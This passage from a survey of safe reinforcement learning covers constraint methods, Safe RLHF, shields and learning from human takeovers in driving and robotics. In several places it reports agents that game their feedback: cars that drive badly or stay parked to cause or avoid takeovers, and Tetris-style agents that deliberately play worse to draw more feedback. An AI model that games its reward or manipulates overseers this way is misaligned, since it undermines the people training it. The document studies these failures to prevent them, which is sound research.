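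This method comes closest to a disapproval signal that prevents the first mistake without anyone there to stop it. The whole process had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than standard reinforcement learning, and contractors caused most of those during their 160 hours of exploration. When the researchers removed every recording that contained an accident and retrained the models, the agent was about as safe as before. It could learn to avoid a drop without seeing anyone fall because people had marked the area near the edge as bad.

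The agent collected two of the three apples on average, so it did not stay safe just by standing still. But the method needs people who can already move around safely, and a model whose simulations are good enough for them to judge. A puck or an arena is easier to model than a caller's reaction to an unexpected sentence.

If engineers can write the model down themselves, a program can calculate which actions to block. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a software library for building such a blocker, known as a shield. For each action it computes:

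risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest achievable probability of harm from s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The shield then either removes every action whose risk exceeds a limit or replaces such an action after the agent chooses it. If every action is too risky, the shield allows only the least risky ones.

A shield doesn't need 120 examples, and it covers situations that no overseer has seen. But its guarantee is only as good as the model it relies on, and writing that model takes considerable expertise. The risk limit also applies to each decision separately. In one of Pranger and Könighofer's examples, the limit is 5% over the next 15 steps. If an agent made ten separate choices, each with a 5% risk, its chance of causing harm would be about 40%. For the booking agent, a shield could be a simple rule that only the customer who made a booking may hear its details, with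 a risk limit of zero.

### A limit on harm instead of a price

Blocking suits actions that a person or a program can recognise one at a time. Other harms come in degrees, such as rudeness or a careless answer about medicine, and a system that blocked every doubtful reply would give few replies. If a penalty for such harms is added to the reward, the agent accepts them whenever the task reward outweighs the penalty. The constrained methods described earlier instead measure harm separately from reward and limit its average.

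*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people usually compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions become the reward. In this study, annotators compared replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also marked each reply as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. A reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons, while a cost model learned from the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels, giving positive scores to harmful replies and negative scores to harmless ones.

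Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the questions easier to answer. Annotators agreed with one another 69% of the time about helpfulness and 67% about safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

During training, the language model maximises reward − β × cost. This resembles reward addition with the sign reversed, except that the designer sets a limit on the average cost instead of setting the weight β, which is a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm raises β when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

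Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran the whole process three times. Harmful replies to their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. Each round used new data, and from the second round on the researchers added prompts that had defeated the previous model, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the constraint. A comparison with seven fixed values of β, from 0.01 to 100, is better evidence of the constraint's effect. The extreme values hurt either helpfulness or harmlessness, and the moderate ones still did worse than the adjustable weight, as judged by GPT-4.

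The cost model is another source of error. The version trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of test replies as safe or unsafe. A language model can therefore be within the limit by the cost model's estimate but over it in people's judgment.

### How an adjustable penalty breaks the limit

An adjustable β responds to violations, so some have to happen first. Suppose the booking agent already knows that a breach is worth 0.9 and the alternatives 0.6. It explores by ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, and the limit is 0.05 breaches per call. After every 100 calls, the algorithm updates the weight:

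β ← β + 0.1 × (breaches per call − 0.05)

If β starts at 0, the agent prefers the breach until β exceeds 0.3. This takes four batches, with about 370 breaches. β is then 0.35, and the breach rate drops to 0.025, entirely from random choices. Since this rate is below the limit, β slowly falls. After about 20 batches it is back at 0.3, and another batch with more than 90 breaches follows. In the long run, the average settles at exactly the designer's limit of 0.05 breaches per call, but few batches have a rate close to that. Practical algorithms change the policy more gradually, which makes the swings smaller but doesn't remove their cause.

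Several researchers have tried to strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu et al., 2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and adds a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a later method, RAD, that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The guarantee from Chittepu and colleagues applies to the finished model and does not cover behavior during training.

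### Staying within the limit during training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require every policy that the algorithm runs during training to stay within the limits. That includes the slightly altered policies it tries out to find an improvement. They measure harmlessness instead of cost, so the limit is a minimum, and the distance above it is the margin:

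margin = average harmlessness − required minimum

The algorithm maximises this objective, known as a log barrier:

average helpfulness + k × log(margin)

If there are several limits, each has its own term. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the margin approaches 0, and its slope is k divided by the margin. With k = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, the push away from the limit is 0.1 at a margin of 0.5, 1 at a margin of 0.05, and 10 at a margin of 0.005. The barrier gets stronger as the agent approaches the limit, whereas an adjustable β gets stronger after the agent has crossed it.

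The barrier works only while the policy is within the limits, so training has to start with a policy that already meets every limit by some margin. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with a model trained on examples of good replies. Alpaca-7B would probably not have qualified, because it gave harmful replies to half the evaluation prompts.

Nobody can observe the true margin directly, so the algorithm estimates it from people's yes-or-no answers about whether a conversation is acceptable. It assumes a fixed relationship between the answers and the underlying score. Under the usual formula, if a share p of judges say yes, the conversation's own margin is log(p/(1 − p)), or about 1.1 when 75% say yes. The algorithm averages over many conversations and subtracts an allowance for error. If the estimate is 0.30 and the allowance is 0.12, it uses a margin of 0.18.

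To decide how to update the policy, the algorithm tries small random alterations to it, generates pairs of conversations with the old and altered policies, and asks people which conversation in each pair is more helpful and which is more harmless. Both conversations in a pair use the same random numbers, so they differ only where the alteration changes what the agent does. The algorithm then limits each update to using at most half of the cautious margin. In the example, the true margin is at least 0.18 before the update, and so at least 0.09 after it. The random alterations are also small enough to stay inside the limits.

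Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy in the run crosses a limit. They assume that people's answers follow the formula, that small changes to the policy have small effects, and that near any limit some direction leads back to safety.

They compared the method with Liu, Kline and Wei's *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which also learns directly from human judgments but uses an adjustable weight. The first test was an artificial task with six states, three actions and three limits. The second used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model:

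| Test | Method | Policies beyond a limit | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial task, reliable feedback | Log barrier | 0% | 0.58 below the best possible |
| Artificial task, reliable feedback | Adjustable weight | 66.6% | 0.08 below |
| Artificial task, noisy feedback | Log barrier | 0% | 0.93 below |
| Artificial task, noisy feedback | Adjustable weight | 68.9% | 0.18 below |
| Language model | Log barrier | 0% | Helpfulness of 2.74 |
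| Language model | Adjustable weight | 43.5% | Helpfulness of 2.94 |

In the artificial task, the best possible score was 5.31 and both methods started at 3.87. With noisy feedback, the log barrier achieved only about a third of the available improvement. The adjustable weight met the limits on average over the second half of training, which is all its theory guarantees, but Chen and colleagues tried several settings for it and each produced violations in at least 33% of policies.

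The 0% result for the language model is weaker evidence than it appears. The smallest margin the researchers measured was 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.05, so they could have missed a slight violation. They also set the error allowances from the data rather than from the worst-case constants in the proof. The judges were simulations based on Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models, not people.

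Human judges would have been infeasible because each run on the language model used about 157 million judgments. At 0.8 seconds per judgment, the pace of the Pong overseer, one run would take a person about four years of nonstop work, and reading a reply takes longer than checking the position of a paddle.

According to the theory, the number of judgments is so large because its leading term grows as ε⁻⁸, where ε is the acceptable shortfall in performance. Halving ε requires 4 times as many updates, 16 times as many conversations per update and 4 times as many judges per conversation, which multiplies that term by 256. A second term grows with the fifth power of the number of adjustable parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies it by 32. Chen and colleagues kept the language model fixed and trained only eight added parameters.

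Vignola and colleagues avoid the need for human judgments by assuming that the agent can measure the cost directly. The agent is instead uncertain about how the world responds to its actions. The algorithm draws many possible models of the world that fit the data so far, and accepts a policy only if it keeps the cost within the limit in all of them. If each model has a 1% chance of being close to the truth, 299 models give a 95% chance that at least one is. As data accumulate, the models agree more, and the agent can use policies that were previously too uncertain. The researchers found that far fewer models than their theory requires were enough in simulation and on real robots.

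### A safe average can include a terrible reply

Dai and colleagues first wanted every reply to have a cost at or below 0. They changed this to a limit on the average cost because they saw no straightforward way to guarantee it for all possible replies. With an average, harmless replies can offset a harmful one. If 19 replies have a cost of −1 and the twentieth has a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, which satisfies a limit of 0.

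Chen and colleagues' guarantee has the same gap, because it applies to the average behaviour of each policy. It also allows harmlessness to decline as long as it stays above the minimum. In their language-model test, average harmlessness fell from about 3.1 to 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 5 as the model became more helpful. The algorithm allowed this decline by design, because the minimum was 2.25.

A designer could try to prevent even a single breach by making the limit on average harm extremely strict. For a 99% chance of no breach in 1,000 calls, the booking agent would need a rate of about one breach in 100,000 calls. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require checking about 300,000 calls without finding a breach. A rule that compares the caller's identity with the name on the booking takes far less work and checks every call. The limit on average harm can then cover rude or careless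 replies, which are tolerable unless they form a pattern.

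## Human takeovers as a training signal for robots and vehicles

An identity check can protect the booking agent's customers, but nobody can write a rule for every way a car can leave the road or a robot can crush a memory card. A person usually watches these machines with a steering wheel or joystick within reach and takes control when something goes wrong. During a takeover, the person's actions replace the agent's for as many time steps as needed.

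A human takeover stops the agent and demonstrates an alternative, whereas a disapproval button gives feedback after the event and leaves the agent in control. But taking over a car requires a competent driver who is paying attention at that moment, while even someone who can't drive can object to a near miss. Some actions are also too fast to correct. When researchers taught a robot to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, they relied on 30 recorded demonstrations because real-time correction was impractical.

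Suppose a car that is learning to drive drifts left towards a parked van. It selects an action that would keep it going left, but a person overrides it and steers right. The car could learn from the drift, from the overridden action, or from the person's steering. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers developed methods based on each.

### Penalising the step before a takeover

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, start from the idea that a mistake is often easier to spot than to correct well. A safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard at the last moment, when it should learn to stay out of such situations. Their agent therefore learns from the timing of the takeover:

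R = −1 if the person takes over at the next step, and 0 otherwise

This replaces the task reward. In the example, the car's leftward drift gets the −1, and ordinary value learning passes the penalty back to earlier steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.97, an action that always leads to the penalty ten steps later has a value of −0.97¹⁰, or about −0.74. The car can therefore learn to avoid the approach to the van as well as the last bad move.

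The person's corrections can be clumsy as long as they come at the right times. Luo and colleagues tested this on a simulated two-legged walker, with a program in place of a human expert. The program scored only about 20 on a scale where a good expert scores 100, but it decided when to step in using a better estimate of how good the walker's actions were. The RLIF agent reached 103, while agents that imitated the same expert scored between 12 and 20. When the expert stepped in at random times, the RLIF agent scored only 19.

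An agent with no task reward can also avoid takeovers by doing nothing useful, unless the person takes over for that too. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the original RLIF with a version that also received rewards for success and penalties for safety violations. On a simulated cabinet-opening task, the two did about equally well for 3,000 steps, then the original quickly got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the original learning mainly to avoid interventions.

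### Storing takeovers as demonstrations

HIL-SERL, a system for training robot arms, keeps the task reward and also learns from the person's actions. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) first record 20 to 30 demonstrations and train an image classifier to recognise success. The robot then practises while a person corrects it with a 3D mouse. It earns a reward of 1 when the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise.

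The system has two stores of experience. The first starts with the demonstrations, and the second holds what happens during practice. The person's corrections go into both, but the robot's own steps go only into the second. Each update draws half its examples from each store and moves the action values as follows:

Q(s, a) → R + γQ(s′, a′)

Here a is the action the robot carried out, even if the person chose it, and a′ is the action the current policy would choose next. This is off-policy learning because the robot improves its policy using actions that someone else may have chosen. If the person controls 5% of the practice steps, about 52.5% of the examples in each update come from a person.

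The robot looks for actions with a high Q instead of copying the person, so it can abandon a clumsy correction when it finds something better. But the method doesn't penalize the robot for a takeover. In the driving example, the method would store the leftward drift as ordinary experience, and the drift could look harmless if the person's rescue led to success. Luo and colleagues advise against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because they make the robot overestimate its action values.

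### Raising and lowering action values

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, use both actions at the moment of a takeover. Their method, HACO, has no task reward. Whenever the person overrides the agent, training reduces this difference:

Q(s, agent's action) − Q(s, person's action)

In the example, this lowers the value of continuing left and raises the value of steering right. Ordinary updates without the reward then spread these values to steps where the agent was driving by itself.

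These values have a loophole: if the person's actions are valuable, the agent gains by forcing the person to act. When Li and colleagues trained an agent on the values alone, it drove straight for the edge of the road and never completed a test drive. HACO therefore adds a cost at the first step of each takeover:

cost = 1 − cos(angle between the agent's action and the person's action)

Suppose an action consists of two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. If the agent proposes (0.5, 0.5) and the person chooses (−0.5, 0.5), the two actions are at right angles and the cost is 1. If the person chooses (0.3, 0.5), the cost is only about 0.03. Basing the cost on the angle helps because people react late and may take over when the agent is already correcting itself. With a flat cost of 1 per takeover, the agent learned to stay parked at the start. Li and colleagues could run some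 of these variants only once, but both failures were total.

Proxy value propagation (PVP), which first appeared in 2023, sets the values directly. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use these targets:

Q(s, person's action) → 1

Q(s, overridden action) → −1

Q(s, a) → γ × (highest Q in the next state), for every action carried out

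The actions a person overrides can't simply be given a reward of −1, because a reward update depends on what happened next, and those actions were never carried out. That leaves only a reward of +1 for the person's own actions. Peng and colleagues found that an agent trained this way did not learn the task, however much help it got. It behaved badly to cause takeovers, because each one earned it more reward.

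In the driving example, PVP labels the overridden action −1 but doesn't label the drift before it. The person's correction has a value of 1, so the drift that led to it can have a value of γ, which is nearly as high. The car therefore learns to correct a drift, but PVP does little to discourage drifting in the first place, whereas RLIF penalizes the drift itself.

### Counting collisions during training

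HACO's main experiment is one of the few in this area to count violations during training. A simulated car had to reach its destination past moving traffic, cones and warning triangles, while a person sat at a steering wheel and pedals, ready to take over. Every collision counted as a violation.

Li and colleagues compared HACO with learners that had no human help. These learners used PPO or SAC, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, with either a fixed collision penalty or the kind of adjustable penalty described in the previous section. HG-DAgger and IWR imitate the person's actions, including those during takeovers.

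| Learner | Human takeovers | Training violations | Steps | Success in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, fixed penalty | No | 24,340 | 1,000,000 | 69% |
| PPO, adjustable penalty | No | 11,640 | 1,000,000 | 51% |
| SAC, fixed penalty | No | 2,760 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| SAC, adjustable penalty | No | 1,840 | 1,000,000 | 73% |
| IWR | Yes | 77 | 50,000 | 64% |
| HG-DAgger | Yes | 38 | 50,000 | 4% |
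| HACO | Yes | 30 | 30,000 | 83% |

The person controlled about 8,300 of HACO's 30,000 steps, or 28%, in a session of about 50 minutes. The 50,000 steps for each imitation method include 30,000 that a person had driven beforehand.

HACO and SAC with a fixed penalty did almost equally well in the test, but HACO had about 92 times fewer violations during training. Most of that reduction came from HACO learning in a thirty-third of the steps. Per thousand steps, HACO had 1.0 violations and SAC had 2.8. The per-step comparison is probably a little unfair to HACO, because SAC's average includes a long period after it had learned the basics.

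Thirty collisions in 50 minutes would still be far too many on a real road, and they happened with an attentive person at the wheel. The safer training also didn't make the finished HACO car a safer driver. On its own, it averaged 0.79 collisions per test drive, compared with about 0.72 for both versions of SAC and 0.16 for a person. HACO's results come from three runs with one person in each, and those for the two imitation methods come from a single run.

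In a second simulator, CARLA, HACO trained for ten minutes and 8,000 steps to match the 35% success rate that PPO reached after 500,000 steps. HACO also had about 12 violations in testing, compared with 81 for PPO, but Li and colleagues did not report the number of collisions during that training.

They also prove an upper limit on failures during training. Let e be the highest probability that the person's own action is unsafe, m the highest rate at which the person lets an unsafe action through, and K the size of the range of actions the person tolerates. Then:

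expected failures ≤ [e + m + γe²K/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

Later failures count for less, as later rewards do in the return. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and both error rates at 0.001, the limit is about 0.21. If the driver's attention slips and m rises to 0.01, the limit rises to about 1.1. The limit does not depend on the agent's skill, so it holds from the first step of training, but how low it is depends on the driver's error rates.

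### When takeovers are late or mistaken

People take over for reasons other than danger. *Q-OIL* (2026) describes eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, and their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A method that penalises every takeover equally can't distinguish poor performance, such as stalling, from unacceptable behaviour.

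The timing of interventions also varies. Zhang and colleagues had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would step in. Over half the interventions differed by more than a third of a second between viewings, and 13% of one operator's differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The same action may therefore be penalized on one occasion but not on another.

Their method, GAINS, deals with this by learning the spread of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. The robot receives a reward of 10 for a success and −1 for a safety violation or the step before a takeover. It compares several candidate actions by their lowest returns, usually the bottom 50% or 70%.

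Suppose pushing a box quickly returns 10 half the time and −1 otherwise, while pushing it slowly always returns 3. The quick push has the higher average, 4.5, but a robot that considers only the worst 70% of outcomes would push slowly, because the quick push then averages about 2.1. If the robot considered the worst 90%, the quick push would average about 3.9, and the robot would choose it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, learning was worse with the 90% setting, and on one task it was also worse with the very cautious 10% setting.

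GAINS is the other method here with a count of violations during training. In a simulated box-arranging task, where violations included moving too fast or leaving the workspace, removing the cautious choice of actions added an average of 28 violations over the whole run and lowered the success rate by 13.4%. Another variant, which responded less strongly to large errors in its value estimates, had fewer violations than the full method because it made too little progress on the task to commit as many. Its success rate was 30.7% lower. These figures are averages over three runs. People decided when to intervene, but previously trained policies supplied the corrections, so the experiment tested inconsistent timing but not clumsy human control.

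OHP-RL changes how much weight a takeover gets. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, train the robot on the task reward and add this loss wherever a person has intervened:

loss = g(s) × (distance from the person's action − distance from the overridden action)

Reducing the loss pulls the robot's choice towards the person's action and away from the one the person rejected. The gate g(s) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the strength of the pull. Its target is:

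1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(s, person's action) − Q(s, robot's current action)]))

When the robot values both actions equally, the target is 0.5. If the values lie between 0 and 1, as the task reward does, the target stays between about 0.27 and 0.73. The person's influence weakens where the robot has found something that earns more reward. This is useful when the correction was merely clumsy but wrong when it was a prohibition, and a fading β has the same problem.

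In one of Mo and colleagues' three tasks, the robot had to press a bell from above without knocking it over. The learned gate was strongest close to the bell, where a sideways approach was most dangerous. The success rate was 100% with the learned gate and 76% with a gate fixed at 0.5. They also tested takeovers that only moved the robot to safety without helping it with the task, as emergency takeovers often do. On the hardest task, moving a bag of sand, this change reduced OHP-RL's success rate from 68% to 52%. The success rate of a rival method that imitated the person's actions fell from 66% to 30%.

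*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes more use of successful human experience. It learns a reference policy and its values from that experience, then penalises the robot's value estimates if they fall below the reference. This gives the robot an estimate of which steps lead to success long before it can finish the task itself. The method also lowers the values of up to ten of the robot's steps before each takeover.

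A second component, the "fence", keeps learning close to what people do. For actions outside the fence, the robot replaces its learned value with:

Q(s, a) = Q(s, reference action) − c − (distance from the reference action)²

The constant c is the penalty for one time step. An unfamiliar action can therefore never look better than the reference action, but the robot can still improve on the person inside the fence. The fence affects which actions the robot learns to prefer but, unlike blocking, does not stop an action before it reaches the motors.

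People can also mark a state as unrecoverable, which assigns it the value of never succeeding. This label is similar to the separate button for serious mistakes suggested earlier, but it marks a failed task rather than a harm.

### Success and speed on real robots

The results on physical robots show how well and how quickly these methods learn, but none of the studies reports a count of training violations on them:

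| Method | Tasks | Training time | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLIF (2023) | Inserting a peg | 20 minutes | 100% |
| RLIF (2023) | Unfolding a cloth | Seven rounds of practice | 95% |
| HIL-SERL (2024) | Twelve assembly and handling tasks | 1 to 6 hours each | 100% |
| OHP-RL (2026) | Bell, rolling ball, bag of sand | Not given | 100%, 70%, 68% |
| GAINS (2026) | Picking up a spoon, inserting a USB plug | 35 to 60 minutes | Over 90% |
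| ReF-HIL (2026) | Five tasks, including cable routing | 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% | 92% to 100% |

HIL-SERL's tasks included fitting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling a shelf and using two arms to thread a timing belt over pulleys. Imitation learners, which had the same amount of human help on most tasks, succeeded about 50% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 for HIL-SERL. On the hard tasks, takeovers mattered more than extra demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, the system succeeded 48% of the time with the memory card and never with a car dashboard, though it still learned to flip an object in a pan every time.

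Luo and colleagues report that the robot learned to assemble the motherboard without damaging its delicate parts. This is encouraging, but the robot also had a controller that limited the force it could apply, so the lack of damage can't be attributed to the takeovers alone.

Later groups could not always reproduce HIL-SERL's perfect scores on their own tasks. It succeeded in at most 17% of attempts on the five ReF-HIL tasks, and in 98%, 36% and 16% on the three OHP-RL tasks. The ReF-HIL comparison gave it much less time than it had in most of the original experiments, and used different objects and operators. HACO did even worse on the OHP-RL tasks, at 6% or less, though it had outperformed every other learner on the simulated road. Mo and colleagues attribute its low scores to its lack of a task reward. Success rates from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking these methods.

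Two systems from September 2026 use separate parts of a human takeover as training signals. *Res-HIL* (2026) shapes the reward with the timing of the takeover and trains the policy directly on the person's actions. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), the operator presses a foot pedal to take control of a robot hand, and the system uses the pedal record to train a model that predicts takeovers and steers the policy away from risk.

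### Taking the person out of the loop

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that constant supervision limits how far this kind of training can grow, since people tire, react at different speeds and cost money by the hour. In their system, AutoSERL, a person performs the task once and chooses two recovery points along the recorded path. Three rules then replace the supervisor:

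1. If the robot's hand strays more than 2 centimetres from the next stretch of the path, the system moves it back to within 5 millimetres, unless that would mean going backwards.
2. If the robot makes no progress for 20 steps near the object, the system returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.
3. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the system switches off the first two rules for the rest of training.

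On each of six tasks, such as inserting a plug and opening a drawer, AutoSERL succeeded in 50 out of 50 attempts after 8 to 45 minutes of training. An earlier system with 20 demonstrations and no interventions succeeded in 0 to 20 out of 50 after the same training time. HIL-SERL, with a person supervising, also succeeded in all 50 attempts on each task. It took longer to train than AutoSERL on three tasks, the same time on two and slightly less on one.

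These results are good evidence that simple rules can replace a person in helping a robot learn short, repetitive tasks. They are weaker evidence about safety, because Liu and colleagues did not count collisions or other violations. The rules intervene when the robot strays too far from a path or stops making progress, not when it is in danger. They protect the robot from obstacles only because the person avoided those obstacles in the demonstration. When the researchers removed the second rule, the robot did worse than with no interventions, because the first rule could guide it into positions where it nearly failed.

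The third rule improves learning but reduces protection. In the drawer task, when the interventions stayed on throughout, performance peaked and then declined as the robot came to depend on them. Switching them off solved this but removed the safeguards while the robot was still exploring. That is acceptable for a robot pulling at a drawer, but a car near pedestrians would need a safeguard that stays on after its first successful drive.

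Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single demonstration can't prepare the system for widely varying failures. *UniIntervene++* (2026) replaces the rules with a second learned agent, which decides when to step in and when to hand back control. The method keeps a human override as an external safety layer, so a person still has to be ready to stop the robot even when nobody is teaching it.

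## How much human time it takes, and how good the feedback is

AutoSERL could replace its supervisor with three rules because the robot only had to follow a known path. An agent that has to learn what people object to needs their judgments, which take time to collect. Saunders and colleagues spent more than four hours watching Pong to teach a blocker one simple rule. Longer sessions don't necessarily help, because tired trainers give worse feedback.

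### The limits of a human trainer

Trainers react late, and the delay varies by task. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) tested the delay on themselves before running a study with 50 trainers. Feedback best matched the agent's actions when it was shifted back in time by 2 seconds in Bowling and 1 second in two maze games.

Trainers also get bored. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier experiment by Cakmak and Thomaz in which an agent kept asking its teachers questions. Some teachers reported that they had begun to "turn their brain off" or had lost track of what they were teaching. TAMER agents don't ask questions, but rating one step after another is also repetitive. Karalus and Lindner point out that slow progress also discourages trainers, because they can't see their feedback having an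 effect.

People may use the same rating scale differently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people sorted clips of an agent's behaviour into rating classes, and some put only one clip in certain classes.

Trainers may also mean different things when they give no feedback. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* reports that some trainers use silence to signal whether an action was right or wrong, and that agents learn much faster when they interpret this silence correctly. An agent that always interprets silence the same way will therefore misread some trainers.

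### Getting trainers to give more feedback

In 2013, Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, tested whether an agent could hold its trainer's attention by displaying information about itself. They analysed 51 people who trained TAMER agents to play Tetris over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. Some saw only the game. Others also saw a bar graph of either the lines cleared in each game or the agent's uncertainty about its moves. The researchers calculated uncertainty from the distances d₁, d₂ and d₃ between the current state and the three most similar states that the trainer had already rated:

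uncertainty = 0.55d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.15d₃

| Graph | People | Training time | Button presses | Lines cleared by the final agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Baseline | Baseline | 927 |
| Lines cleared | 16 | 3.2 times as long | 2.7 times as many | 1,242 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 2.3 times as long | 4.9 times as many | 645 |

The people who saw the uncertainty graph gave the most feedback but trained the worst agents. The differences in final scores were not statistically significant and could be due to chance, but the extra feedback didn't bring a matching improvement. Li and colleagues suspect that people were pressing buttons to lower the uncertainty bar, and quote the management saying "you get what you measure". If they are right, a graph of the booking agent's success rate could distract a trainer from privacy breaches, which raise that rate.

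In an experiment by Knox and colleagues, agents deliberately chose worse moves whenever feedback became sparse. Trainers gave feedback more often, but the agents performed worse. Outside a game, choosing worse actions to get feedback would also be dangerous.

A better interface can help people give more feedback in the same amount of time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts spent 21 minutes with each of two tools for comparing simulated robots' behaviour. They gave 86.7% more preferences when they could compare groups of behaviours instead of pairs, and this led to a better policy in seven of the ten sessions.

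Trainers may also prefer telling an agent what to do over judging what it has done. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, ten students rated an agent's last move in Mountain Car with "yes" or "no", while ten others told it to go left or right. The second group were more confident in their advice and felt that the agent followed it better. They had good reason to feel this way, because the agent carried out their suggestions at once, whereas a "yes" or "no" only changed its reward by 1.

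### GUIDE: ten minutes of continuous ratings

Zhang and colleagues designed GUIDE to collect more information per minute than a trainer can provide with two buttons. The trainer moves a mouse pointer over a window next to the game, and the pointer's position sets a rating between −1 and 1 at every step. The system shifts the ratings back by the fixed delay and adds them to the task reward (reward addition with β = 1).

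While the trainer rates the agent, a neural network learns to predict the ratings from the agent's situation and action. After ten minutes the trainer leaves, and this human-signal model (Ĥ) supplies the ratings for ten more minutes of training. The researchers set aside one in five runs to check the model's predictions, in case it has only memorised the session.

Fifty people with no training in the tasks or algorithms rated agents in three games for $20 a session. The games were a version of Bowling; Find Treasure, in which the agent explored a maze and could see only the parts it had already uncovered; and Hide-and-Seek, in which it chased an opponent controlled by a simple program through a maze. Both maze games gave 10 points for success and −1 for every step.

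In Bowling, all the methods scored about the same. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same learning algorithm without a trainer, and it reached that algorithm's level in half the time. It also did much better than a version of Deep TAMER that the researchers adapted to these games, though that comparison favours GUIDE because Deep TAMER doesn't use the task reward.

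Adding praise to the reward can lead agents to go round in circles, but these games were well protected against it. In the maze, a rating adds at most 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 1, so the total for any step that doesn't reach the goal is at most 0. Bowling ends after ten rolls whatever the agent does.

The results also depended on the trainer. Each person first took six short tests, such as clicking when a screen changed colour or mentally rotating a shape, and people with higher scores tended to train better agents. The two puzzles about rotating and fitting shapes were the best predictors overall. Reaction time also mattered in Hide-and-Seek, a fast-paced game.

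Fifty untrained people is an unusually large sample for this field, and the study is strong evidence that ordinary trainers can speed up learning within minutes. It did not measure violations during training, and a short session is a poor way to teach an agent about rare ones. If the booking agent breaches privacy in 2.5% of calls and each call lasts three minutes, a trainer can rate about three calls in ten minutes and has only a 7% chance of hearing a breach. The model that takes over from the trainer would probably have no example of the trainer objecting to one.

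### Pref-GUIDE: comparing moments a few seconds apart

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reused the recordings of those 50 people to look for changing standards. The same person often rated similar-looking moments very differently at different times in a session, especially in the maze games. They attribute this to trainers rewarding an agent for exploring at first and later expecting it to head for the goal. Lapses of attention would also make ratings inconsistent, so this evidence doesn't establish how much of the inconsistency comes from rising standards.

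If a trainer's standards rise, a model that tries to predict the ratings themselves can learn the wrong preference. Suppose that early in Find Treasure a trainer gives 0.1 for standing still and 0.4 for wandering, and later gives −0.3 for wandering and 0.5 for heading towards the treasure. The average rating for wandering is 0.05, below the 0.1 for standing still. The model would learn that standing still is better, though the trainer never thought so.

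Pref-GUIDE avoids this by comparing only ratings that the trainer gave within a few seconds of each other:

1. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover about 5 seconds.
2. It compares every pair of these, 45 in all, and marks the moment with the higher rating as better.
3. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, it marks the pair as a tie.
4. It trains a reward model r to predict the results, using P(A is better than B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

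In the example, early comparisons rank wandering above standing still, and later ones rank heading for the treasure above wandering, so the model can learn the right order.

Ji and Chen recruited no new trainers. They took the agents from the end of the original human sessions, which by their account lasted 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 in the maze games, and trained them for another 15 and 50 minutes respectively. With feedback from the 15 people who had scored highest on the tests, agents trained on comparisons did better than GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. Comparing ratings corrects for slow shifts in a trainer's standard, but not for ratings that were poor to begin with.

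A second version therefore combines the trainers' reward models. Each of the 50 models predicts which of two moments is better, and the average prediction becomes the label for a new model. If 40 models rate A higher and 10 rate B higher, the label is around 0.8 in favour of A. This version performed best overall, and in both maze games it outperformed a detailed reward that experts designed by hand. It also worked about as well with all 50 trainers as with the top 15. A single model trained on everyone's comparisons did worse in the maze games, probably because people gave conflicting ratings to similar moments.

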